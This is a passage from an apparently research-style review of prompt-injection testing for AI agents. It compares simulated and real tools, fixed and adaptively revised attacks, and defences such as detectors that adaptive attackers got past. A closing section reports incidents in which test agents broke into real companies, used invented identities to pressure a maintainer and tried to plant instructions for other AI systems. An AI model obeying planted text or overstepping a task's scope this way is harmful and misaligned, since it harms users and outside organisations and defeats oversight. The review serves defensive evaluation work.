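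When a call changed nothing, the models correctly left the data unchanged in 97% to 100% of cases. They were much less accurate when a call did change something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the resulting data correctly in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven or more. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because it required an exact match and some values depend on things a model can't predict, such as the clock time.

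The model's replies were correct much more often than its records. In the cases with three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave exactly the right reply 76.5% of the time. When the reply was right but the record was wrong, an agent under test would receive a convincing confirmation despite the error in the stored data. In the expense-form test, for example, an imitated mail tool might confirm that it had sent the message but record the wrong recipient. A state check that searched for the stranger's address would then miss the theft.

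Tools written as code, like AgentDojo's, avoid this fault, but they can still behave differently from the real service. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated applications that normally require a personal account, and checked one simulation, of the office application Lark, against the original. They used 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools. Half the calls had succeeded and half had failed. Before each comparison, they put the simulation into the same state as the real service so that a missing user or calendar couldn't cause a difference.

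| Simulation built from | Valid calls it accepted | Invalid calls it rejected | Agreement with the real service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Observed calls and replies | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

In a security test, a simulation that rejects valid calls can stop both an attack that would have worked and the user's task. One that accepts invalid calls lets an attack succeed where the real service would have refused it. The version built from documentation accepted invalid calls in 8 of 25 cases.

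The 94% comes from only 50 calls, so its 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%, and the check covers only one application. It measures how the tools respond, not how a model would behave when using them. Still, a team could make the same comparison for its own mail or payment tool with a few dozen recorded calls and no attacks.

### Starting at the planted instruction

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when testers skip the early part of a task. The agents operated a complete Linux desktop with a browser, connected to copies of a forum, a file-sharing site and a chat service. For example, a user might ask the agent to install a program by following a forum post. An attacker has added text to the post, intended to make the agent send, delete or alter the user's files, or disrupt the computer.

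In most of their runs, a script opened the page with the planted text and the agent started from there. Everything after that point was real, unlike in a typical live-model test, but these runs also set reach to 1, so they don't test whether the agent would get to the planted text by itself. For 50 tasks, the researchers also let the agent start from the beginning and find the page.

| Agent | Attack success, started at the planted text | Attack success, started at the beginning |
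|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, checks overridden | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, had an injection detector and asked the user to confirm critical actions. In the middle row, the harness gave permission every time, as an inattentive user might.

The agents rank in the same order in both columns. But the rate fell by half for Claude and by almost four fifths for Operator with its checks, so no single correction factor would convert the left column's rates into the right column's.

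The drop probably looks larger than it was. Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks because attacks on them had succeeded most often across agents when the agent started at the planted text. On all 864 cases, attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9% and against Operator in 7.6%. When tasks are chosen for their high scores, some of those scores are due to luck, so repeating the same test would give lower ones. Liao and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Their breakdown of the runs from the beginning gives one outcome per task, and if each outcome comes from a single run, part of the drop comes from the difference in counting. The wording of the user's request also differed slightly. The 10-step limit on the shorter runs would have made the drop look smaller, but it could have had little effect on success rates that were already close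 to 100%.

#### Where the attacks failed

The researchers read through the runs from the beginning and recorded why each attack failed. Their counts roughly correspond to reach, proposal and effect, if an agent that "ignored" the planted text had reached it. The table leaves out Operator with its checks on, where a safety check or a permission request stopped 33 of the 50 attacks. It also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, because its published outcomes add up to 47 instead of 50.

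| Agent | Reached the planted text | Of those, followed it | Of those, finished the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks overridden | 39 of 50 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 23 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

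Liao and colleagues attribute the difference between the two starting points largely to limits in the agents' abilities, such as difficulty finding the right page. That fits the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 22 of the 25 failed attacks ended because the agent got lost or couldn't finish. It fits Operator less well, because with its checks overridden, Operator reached the planted text and ignored it 16 times, although attacks on the same tasks succeeded 94% of the time when it started there.

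So the proposal rate itself seems to have changed with the starting point. An agent that has already spent several steps on the user's request may be more committed to it, or the changed wording and the counting of repeated runs may explain most of the difference. Nobody has tested this. Either way, a team can't safely predict the browser result by multiplying the proposal rate from a live-model test by a reach and an effect measured elsewhere.

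By contrast, the newer models in the table, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, nearly always found the page and finished almost every attack they began to follow. Because their reach and effect are close to 1, their attack success rate is almost the same as their proposal rate, which is what the cheaper tests measure. Opus 4.6 has lower rates because it identified the planted text as an attack in the other 25 runs.

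This suggests that cheaper tests may predict the real rate better as agents become more capable, at least where no monitor or confirmation step gets in the way. It also means that adjustments based on older agents go out of date. A team that learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to halve its live-model results would now underestimate the risk. *WASP* exposed a similar problem with its clumsy web agents. This is an inference from the breakdown, though, because Liao and colleagues didn't run the two newest models from both starting points.

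### The same model in different software

Several studies have kept the model fixed and changed the software around it, as a team does when it moves from a live-model test to the finished product.

An early example involves harmful requests from users rather than prompt injection. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) collected 100 harmful tasks, such as writing an email to trick someone into revealing a social security number. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the tasks in an ordinary chat and 74 as a browser agent, so the chat test underestimated the agent's figure by a factor of about six.

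The browser agent had tools and a different prompt, and the researchers had reworded the requests so that it had to send the email and not just write it, so the browser alone may not account for the rise. The study dates from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated it with newer models. It also doesn't show that injections work more often in a browser, because refusing a user's request and disregarding a stranger's are different things for a model to learn. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way as an agent as it does in chat.

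Studies of coding agents come closer to prompt injection, because the attacker's text sits in files that the agent reads. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) ran the same Claude Opus model on the same project files, which contained malicious setup instructions. The model detected the attack in 10 of 10 runs in Anthropic's Claude Code and 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

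The paper attributes this result to Claude Code pausing before it executes a command, which gives the model a chance to act on any signs of an attack it has detected, while Copilot CLI runs the command and reports afterwards. That is plausible, but the two products also have different prompts, and the experiment did not test the effect of the pause separately. Copilot CLI did better against a variant of the attack, which the paper credits to the security instructions in Copilot CLI's prompt. A team that tested only one of these attacks would therefore have chosen a different product depending on which attack it used.

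*ClawSafety* (2026) found a smaller average effect and a similar change of order. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0% of cases in the OpenClaw agent framework and 48.6% in another framework, Nanobot. Averaged over all the models tested in OpenClaw, attacks succeeded most often through "skills" (instruction files that the agent trusts like its own configuration), then email, then web pages. With Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot, attacks through email succeeded more often than those through skills, at 62.5% against 50.0%. A test in one framework could therefore lead a team to protect the wrong channel in the other.

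*ClawSafety* also suggests that the model affects the attack success rate more than the framework does. Within OpenClaw, moving from Sonnet 4.6 to the next safest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the rate by 15 points, while changing the framework raised it by 8.6. *Trojan Horse* (2026), which combined different models with four coding-agent frameworks, likewise concludes that the model matters more and the framework only adjusts the result. These findings are compatible with the reversals, because an average over many attacks can depend mainly on the model even though the outcome of a particular attack depends on the software. A live-model test with generic agent code is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for predicting whether a specific attack will work on the product.

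In a study by the security company Lasso Security, the researchers changed the attacking agent's software and kept the targets the same, so the results don't show how software affects a target's security. Press reports can easily make the study look like one of these comparisons. Underhill (2026), for example, introduces it in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* with the claim that the agent's software can influence red-teaming results as much as the model does.

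Lasso's results are relevant to anyone who uses an AI agent as the attacker. According to TechTalks' *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum*, which quotes one of Lasso's engineers, the team ran 1,000 attacks on simulated applications, using five models in two frameworks. The averages for the two frameworks were almost identical, but one model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded 22 times in LangChain's deepagents framework and only once in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The software that translated between Kimi and Anthropic's format had broken the exchange, and the attacker stopped after a single turn on average. A team that saw only the Claude Agent SDK result might have wrongly concluded that the target had resisted the attacks.

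Attacks also succeed less often when testers move them to different software. *Trojan Horse* took poisoned project files that had worked against one coding agent and replayed them on another. Attacks that stole data succeeded on the new agent in 59% of cases, and attacks that destroyed data in 63%. The rates were lower for tampering with the project (44%) and planting a backdoor (36%), because those attacks depend on how each agent reads and edits code. Attacking the second agent directly worked far more often. So if an attack found with a cheaper test fails in the finished product, the product may still be vulnerable to an attack made for it.

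## Does a realistic target help if the attacks are weak?

Suppose the team tests its expense-form agent in a real browser, with the real monitor and a working mail account, and copies one attack sentence from a 2024 paper into the supplier's page. The agent doesn't send the file to the stranger. The target was realistic, but the result mainly shows that the agent ignores that one sentence. The team chooses the realism of the target and the strength of the attack separately, and can get either one wrong.

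Most of the benchmarks described so far use static attacks, which are texts written before the test and replayed unchanged. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behavior. The two can produce very different results even with a simulated target. For example, the filter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested on AgentDojo looked perfect until they let the attacker revise the text.

### How an attacker uses feedback

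On the expense form, an adaptive attacker plants a first version of the text and watches the agent. If the agent never mentions the text, the format or location may be wrong. If the agent quotes the text and declines, the attacker needs a different approach. If the agent opens the file but sends nothing, only the last part needs work. The attacker rewrites the text and tries again, perhaps privately, by running the same product on their own account.

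*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, collected pages that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the planted instructions unchanged and rewrote the rest of each page to protect privacy. Of the benchmark's 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 contain planted instructions from a real website.

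Each search starts with one of these texts. Before every attempt, the harness restores a sandbox to the same state, then inserts the text and runs the agent. A verifier defined before the search checks which parts of the attacker's goal the agent fulfilled. If the attack failed, one language model reads the record and suggests why, and another writes the next version. The second model may change the wording, format and position of the planted text, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

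The program also keeps an archive of earlier attempts, so that it can build on more than the latest one. It groups them by approach and by the part of the goal they missed. It favours groups that came close to success, gives some preference to groups it has rarely tried, and sometimes returns to the original text. The search stops at the first success or after 64 attempts.

### Fixed and revised texts on the same tasks

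Chen and colleagues ran this search against seven live models on the same 1,024 tasks. In the table, "original text" is the success rate of the first attempt. The "revised" columns give the share of tasks where any of up to 64 attempts succeeded, first for each type of attacker's goal and then for all tasks. An answer goal requires only that the agent's final reply contain certain content, while a state goal requires a change such as a sent message.

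| Model | Original text | Revised: state goals | Revised: answer goals | Revised: all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
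| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

A team that tested with only the original texts could easily have chosen the wrong model. On those texts, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look about equally safe, with 5 and 6 successful attacks, but the revised texts succeed against Kimi K2 on nearly every task. Sonnet 5 looks about four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 on the original texts, but it is the most resistant of the seven models to the revised ones. The original texts are weak even though they are as realistic as attack texts can be, since most come from real websites.

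The state goals are the relevant ones for the expense form, because stealing the file requires an email. The published percentages imply that about 70% of the tasks had answer goals, which raises the overall rates. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks achieved 7.90% of the state goals, far below the headline figure of 30.66%.

The comparison also sets one attempt with the original text against up to 64 attempts, so it doesn't separate the effect of revising the text from the effect of trying repeatedly. The seven targets don't include the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the team tested in other ways.

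Although the paper is about browser agents, these searches don't appear to have used a real browser. The agent received each page as Markdown, a text format with simple marks for headings and links, and had sandboxed tools for files, mail, messages, memory, settings and opening URLs. The attacking model's prompt also includes a warning not to assume that HTML will be rendered. This makes it a live-model test with strong attacks, but some of the successful attack texts might not work after passing through a real browser and the agent's own page conversion.

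The definition of success also matters in a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, which counted any movement towards the planted instruction, even an incomplete one. Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.74% of the pages with valid results, roughly ten times its 2.05% in the table, though the tasks and the agent's prompt were also different. It had correctly flagged the injection on those same pages when asked only to look for attacks. Across 15 models, about 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it could recognise in the separate test. A team therefore can't replace an agent test with a simpler one that asks the model whether a page contains an attack.

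#### Testing defences

Static attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector that checks each page before the agent reads it. It blocked 94.53% of the pages containing the original attack texts. But when the attacker could revise the text against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate with the detector in place was 60.35% after 8 attempts and 84.18% after 64, compared with 78.91% and 93.55% without it. The detector slowed the attacker down, but it also lowered the completion rate for benign tasks from 97.85% to 91.21%.

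In 182 of the 194 successful attacks on state goals, the protected agent also finished the user's task. The employee would see a correctly completed expense form and have little reason to suspect anything.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is probably the best-known paper to find the same with many more defences. Its attackers used gradients (calculations of how changes to the text affect the model's output), reinforcement learning, random search and human effort to get past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. This summary comes from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues. They add that such tests have mostly involved text, and that defences that inspect screenshots or proposed actions have been examined much less.

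### No successes in a real browser

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) used a more realistic target and weaker attacks. Saban's agents operated a real browser on eight purpose-built websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree. He wrote the attacks by hand, partly from descriptions in earlier papers. He reports 0 successes in 140 runs of multi-step tasks against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

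Saban's breakdown implies that at most 136 of the 140 runs contained an attack. In 12 of the 40 runs with attacks modelled on the literature, the agent failed to finish the user's task. GPT-5.4 failed all ten of its email tasks, apparently because it ran out of allowed steps, so its resistance there is weaker evidence. Saban excluded two further runs of a banking task, in which an attack had made the agent stop early, because the task's correct answer had changed during the experiment.

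Saban also varied the agent's instructions. Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 24 of these runs, even when the prompt told it to follow any notices on the page. He concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not the prompt, which is plausible for these attacks.

The same two models behaved differently on 50 cases that used the pages from VPI-Bench. They began to follow the attacker in 1 of 30 cases with pop-ups and 5 of 20 with messages or emails. In most of those five, the agent went to an outside site but got no further than a login page. Beginning to follow the attacker is a looser measure of success, but these cases show that the models don't ignore all planted text in a browser.

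#### A search with five tries

Saban then added an automated attacker that appended random strings to five of his handwritten attacks. It tried each attack on two tasks with each model, with up to five attempts in each of the 20 cases. None of the 100 attempts succeeded.

The attacker's only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded. None had, so it had no basis for preferring one string to another, and its search amounted to guessing. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* would have received feedback on whether the agent had opened the file, which part of the goal remained and how the agent had replied.

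Five tries per case is also very few. Against the agent with the detector, extending the search from 16 to 64 attempts raised the success rate from 69.63% to 84.18%, so even a good search often needs more than 16. The 100 attempts also cover only 20 separate cases, and zero successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 17%, even for this weak attacker.

In one passage, Saban calls the result a ceiling for such attackers. Elsewhere he more accurately calls it a floor and says a trained attacker with many more attempts might well succeed. The whole search cost about US$10.

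#### Why both results can hold

When the attack text is fixed, the two studies roughly agree. If every attack succeeded at the 0.49% rate that *BrowseSafe++* reports for GPT-5.5, 136 runs would produce no successes about half the time. The results differ only when a capable attacker can revise the text, and Saban's small search didn't really test that.

Other differences between the studies may have contributed to the gap in results. Most attacker goals in *BrowseSafe++* required only a particular answer, while Saban's program checked mainly for actions, such as typing a planted code or visiting a certain address. The studies also used different model versions. The real browser may have stopped some attacks too, but neither study ran the revised texts in a real browser, so its share of the difference is unknown.

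Saban's results for coding agents are further evidence that finding no successful attacks in one setting is a poor guide to results in another. The attack was in a skill file, which the agent loads as instructions for its work. The best handwritten attack against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 40 runs, and the best against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 79 of 100. Only one of the three methods worked against Sonnet 4.6, so a team that had tried only the other two would have reported no successes there either.

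Saban attributes the contrast to safety training that concentrates on browsers, and says that only the setting changed. But the attack texts also differed, and a model judge, rather than code, scored the coding runs. The coding attacks have version numbers such as 35 and 41, so they may have gone through far more revisions than the browser attacks. A model also has more reason to trust a skill file than a comment on a web page. The setting probably matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

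### Attacks that nobody can repeat

Published success rates for attacks on web and computer agents are often much higher than Saban's, ranging from 42% to 98%. He thinks the main reason is that automated training produced those attack texts, which may look strange and unlike anything a person would write. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues describe WASP's instructions as human-written. Newer models are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap.

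To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the old attacks on new models, or new attacks on the old ones. Saban audited six earlier studies and found that this is often impossible. By his count, four of them used a target model that has since been retired and attack texts that their researchers never released. However, his own table marks only WASP's target as completely unavailable and lists others as partly available. Saban had also planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct comparison with earlier work, but Anthropic withdrew it from the API before he could.

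Repeating an experiment requires the exact text of each attack, not just a description of the technique. The original texts in *BrowseSafe++* show that two versions of an attack with the same goal on the same page can have very different success rates. A team should therefore save every attack text along with the model version and the record of the run. Without the texts, it can't tell after an update whether the agent has become safer or the new attacks are just weaker. It may have to restrict access to the strongest ones.

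### Adaptive attacks in a real browser

*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) describes a tool that combines a realistic target with adaptive attacks. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. Here, a language model writes a hostile page, the tool opens it in a live browser tab, and the agent gets an ordinary request, such as summarising the page. If the agent clicks a hidden link it has no reason to touch, the tool records a successful attack and uses the result to write the next page.

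The abstract reports that all the AI browsers and extensions tested blocked simple attacks, but that by the tenth round even the best of them failed in 58% to 74% of cases. In the body of the paper, Cohen calls these figures a projection. He also says that his test agent was an in-house simulation and that the results don't reflect the security of any product.

The paper's formula doesn't fit the projection either. It gives the probability of getting past a defence in round i as

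P(i) = 1 − e^(−0.23i)

This equals 50% in round 3 and 90% in round 10, but the table of projected results gives 0% to 8% in round 3 for the same products. The figures are therefore not evidence about real browsers, though the design is sound. A click on the hidden link is a clear sign that the agent obeyed, with little risk of false alarms. The test would miss an agent that obeyed in another way, such as by putting a false statement in its summary.

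Zhang and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on agents in a browser, using local imitations of ten websites. Each attack was a harmless-looking pop-up whose button led to a fake login page, a request for permission or a file download. One agent received only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the page's clickable elements. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

The adaptive attacker had a description of each defence and could use its feedback to revise the pop-up's wording and appearance over up to ten rounds. The researchers then tested the chosen page in three new runs, so that one lucky success couldn't decide the result. The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful action under some of the defences.

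| Defence | With element list: fixed | With element list: adapted | Screenshots only: fixed | Screenshots only: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD-2b, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

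Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on image complexity. The fixed pages had large plain areas, which put them below the check's threshold, so SnapGuard looks like the best defence against them. When the attacker changed the background, most of the protection disappeared. A larger set of fixed pages with the same plain background would not have revealed this.

Averaged over all defences, adapted attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs with both agents. The fixed pages already succeeded in an average of 81% and 78% of runs, because this model clicked on almost any plausible pop-up. The study is therefore good evidence that some defences fail against adaptive attackers, but it provides little evidence about frontier models, and the attacker must be able to display a pop-up.

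Anthropic has tested a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against attacks in a browser. According to Saban, the model's system card, or safety report, gives an attack success rate of 1.29%, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. The attacker gets several attempts, a method called "best-of-N", which makes the test more demanding than one that uses a single fixed text. The improvement is large, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the attacks are internal. The rate also applies only to that attacker. Chen and colleagues attacked the later Sonnet 5 with their own search, without a browser, and succeeded on 7.90% of state goals. The two tests differ in too many ways to show whether the model or the attacker explains the different rates.

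Human attackers can adapt as well, and in the public competition that CAISI analysed, they beat every model at least once.

### Searching on a cheap target and confirming on a costly one

Adaptive attacks need many attempts, and browser runs are slow. Cohen reports that loading a page and running a simple agent takes about eight seconds. At that speed, 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks would take about 146 hours for one model, and an agent that fills in a whole form would take much longer. A team can instead search for attacks against a live model with simulated tools, then replay the most successful ones in the browser. OpenAI's automated attacker also tries attacks in simulation first.

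Whether this works depends on how well attacks transfer from one target to another. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between models, using browser agents on copies of six popular websites. They tried 630 combinations of task and attack text on each of six models. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link.

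| Model | Attack success rate | GPT-5's successful attacks that also beat this model | This model's successful attacks that also beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 56.7% |

GPT-5 was the most resistant model, falling for 13% of the attacks. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones. The results support this. Of the 80 attacks that beat GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also beat DeepSeek-R1, while those 71 were only 26.0% of the 273 that beat DeepSeek-R1. The percentages differ partly because GPT-5 fell for far fewer attacks in total.

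Transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one is the less favourable direction, but it matters more to a team that wants to save money, because the cheap target is often the weaker model. Attacks that work on the weaker model are still worth trying on the stronger one. An attack that beat DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to beat GPT-5 as an average attack from the set (26% against 13%). But the attack texts were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well a text revised against one model would transfer to another.

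The attacks also relied heavily on buttons, which accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5. Many real sites wouldn't let users add a working button to a review or comment.

Small changes to an attack's text can also raise its success rate. When Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of the wording in generic attacks on a calendar task to mention the user's request, the average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. On a food-delivery task, the average rose from 6.7% to 16.7%, although the rate for DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly. A team that knows its agent will mostly fill in expense forms can write attacks for that task, as a real attacker probably would.

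Zhang and colleagues tested attack texts that had been refined by a search. They took pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B and ran them unchanged on Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The agents completed the harmful action in 84% to 95% of runs. But the original pages had already succeeded about 90% of the time on an undefended Qwen3-VL-8B, so these rates may reflect how easily pop-ups mislead small models more than any transfer of the search's improvements.

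None of these experiments moved attacks from simulated tools to a real browser. Many of the poisoned files in *Trojan Horse* failed on a second coding agent, even though that agent was vulnerable to attacks made for it. A team should therefore expect some attacks to fail in the browser, and let the attacker revise the best ones there for a few more rounds. On the expense form, for example, the agent might not scroll far enough to see the planted text, and the attacker could then move the text.

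A search that finds nothing on the simulated target is harder to interpret. The attacker may be too weak, or the simulation may leave out a route that would have worked, such as an instruction inside a picture. One check is to run the same attacker against a model with a known weakness. If it fails there too, its failure against the team's own agent is little evidence that the agent is secure.

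## How can a browser test be both safe and realistic?

If a browser test uses an ordinary network connection, a hijacked agent can email an employee's file to a stranger's address, and whoever owns that address will receive it. A confused agent can also submit a form to a real company or visit sites unrelated to the test. Cutting the connection prevents this, but also removes the searches, logins and outside content that the agent would have in normal use.

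### When test agents reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. These tests all evaluated cyber capability by asking a model to break into a fictional target, often with safeguards switched off. None was an injection test, so they can't show how often a hijacked browser agent would harm an outsider. But some of the causes were faults in the test environment, which a browser test can also have.

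Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left access open. In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a live website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and took login details and data from it. In another run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

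The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber test so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also attempted real prompt injection by trying to plant instructions where other AI systems might read them.

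Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access (Fortune, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had got into the systems of three companies during a test Irregular ran in May. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that one of them had the same name as the fictional target. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised a company was real, and that it did no harm. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems on its side, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

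Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with OpenAI's case, where an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. Closing every known route would have prevented the incidents at Meta and Anthropic, but not the one at OpenAI.

If the copied supplier's page on the expense form fails to load, an agent with an open connection could search for the supplier's name and find a real business. The team should check that no real company uses the invented name, and that the agent can complete the task with what it has. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged them to look for unpermitted ones. Some agents overstepped even with the right instructions. Before the first run, the team should also run a short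 script in the agent's environment to confirm that it can't reach an outside address.

Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. Stating the scope suits a cyber exercise, where the model already knows it is in one. In an injection test, a list of permitted targets would reveal the test to the agent, and no employee would include one in a request to fill in a form. So the team has to enforce the limit in the network and watch the traffic during the run. AISI's general security monitoring detected the unusual transfers only after they had happened, and the institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

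### Precautions and what they cost

Most of the usual precautions replace something real with a version that the team controls.

| Precaution | On the expense form | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable accounts | An invented employee has a new mail account with no access to real company data | The account has no history, and the mail provider may demand extra login checks |
| Invented secrets | The file contains made-up bank details and a unique string | An account number that fails the banks' checksum can't receive money, but a form that validates numbers will reject it |
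| Reserved test domains | The stranger's address ends in .test or .example, which nobody can register | A model may recognise these endings as artificial |
| List of permitted addresses | The browser can open only the supplier's page, the form and the test mail | Searches fail, and so do parts of the page that load from elsewhere |
| Simulated email and payment | A local server stores each message, and a fake bank records each transfer | Real spam filters, fraud checks and replies are missing |
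| Resetting state | Every run starts with the same inbox, files, browser profile and agent memory | Attacks that build up over several sessions can't appear |

A team can avoid recognisable domain endings by registering an ordinary-looking domain of its own. Using an invented, unregistered domain is less safe, because someone else may register it later.

The list of permitted addresses can also distort the score. If the network blocks the stranger's address, the email fails and a state check counts a hijacked agent as safe. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of whether office agents respect permissions, avoids this by putting the destination inside the test. Each run has its own company system of five to seven containers, with records, mail, business services and a receiver for outgoing data, but the agent has no internet connection. The benchmark also leaves out a selected permission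 check so that forbidden actions can succeed, and separate code determines afterwards whether the agent was allowed to take them. For the expense form, the stranger's mailbox would be another account on the test server.

*MemVenom* (2026), a study of attacks through a web agent's stored memory, applies the same principle to other kinds of harm. In its tests, the attacker's targets are pages on the testers' own machine, including a fake bank, a fake file manager and an invented user profile with a unique string like the one in the employee's file.

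Real services are harder to contain than copies, and often harder to automate. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses a simulated Gmail because Google's login requirements make live accounts hard to operate from a virtual machine. A real account made for the tests, like the Google Drive account that Cao and colleagues used, shows how the agent handles the service's actual behaviour. But the agent could also use the account to reach outsiders, so the team has to restrict whom it can share files with.

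Some finished products run their browser on the vendor's servers, which can't open a page that exists only on the team's network. The Frontier Model Forum describes safeguards that stop an agent from automatically fetching addresses that aren't publicly indexed. A private copy of the supplier's page isn't indexed, so a product with these safeguards might refuse to open it, even though it would open the original. The test would then find no successful attacks because the agent never received the planted text. Some products also have a "logged out" mode, in which the agent acts without the user's credentials. Testing in this mode is safer, but the agent lacks the access to mail and files that the theft requires.

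Copies can also differ from real sites in ways that reveal which pages are malicious. *ScamWorld* (2026) rebuilds fraudulent websites, serves nearly all of them locally and supplies synthetic user profiles. It acknowledges that certain fake trust signals appear only on the scam sites, so an agent could in principle use them to identify the scams. The expense-form test would have this flaw if only the attacked version of the supplier's page had a comment section. The clean version needs one too, with harmless comments of about the same length.

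Resetting is easiest when the whole environment is disposable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, starts a fresh container for every run, sets a network policy and limits the number of turns and the cost. It freezes the container before scoring so that processes the agent left running can't change the result. With a live mail account, the team has to clear sent messages, drafts and filters, and one forgotten forwarding rule could leak data from every later run.

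Testers can replay recorded sessions to use realistic material without giving the agent a whole live task. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 real sessions of coding agents and personal agents. It replayed each session on the model under test from the point where an outsider could have planted text, and gave the attacker an objective achievable in one turn. The earlier work is real, but the model under test might never have taken the same steps, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that replaying another model's steps can produce unexpected behaviour. The method also doesn't measure reach, and its one-turn objectives leave out longer attacks.

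### Can the agent tell that it is in a test?

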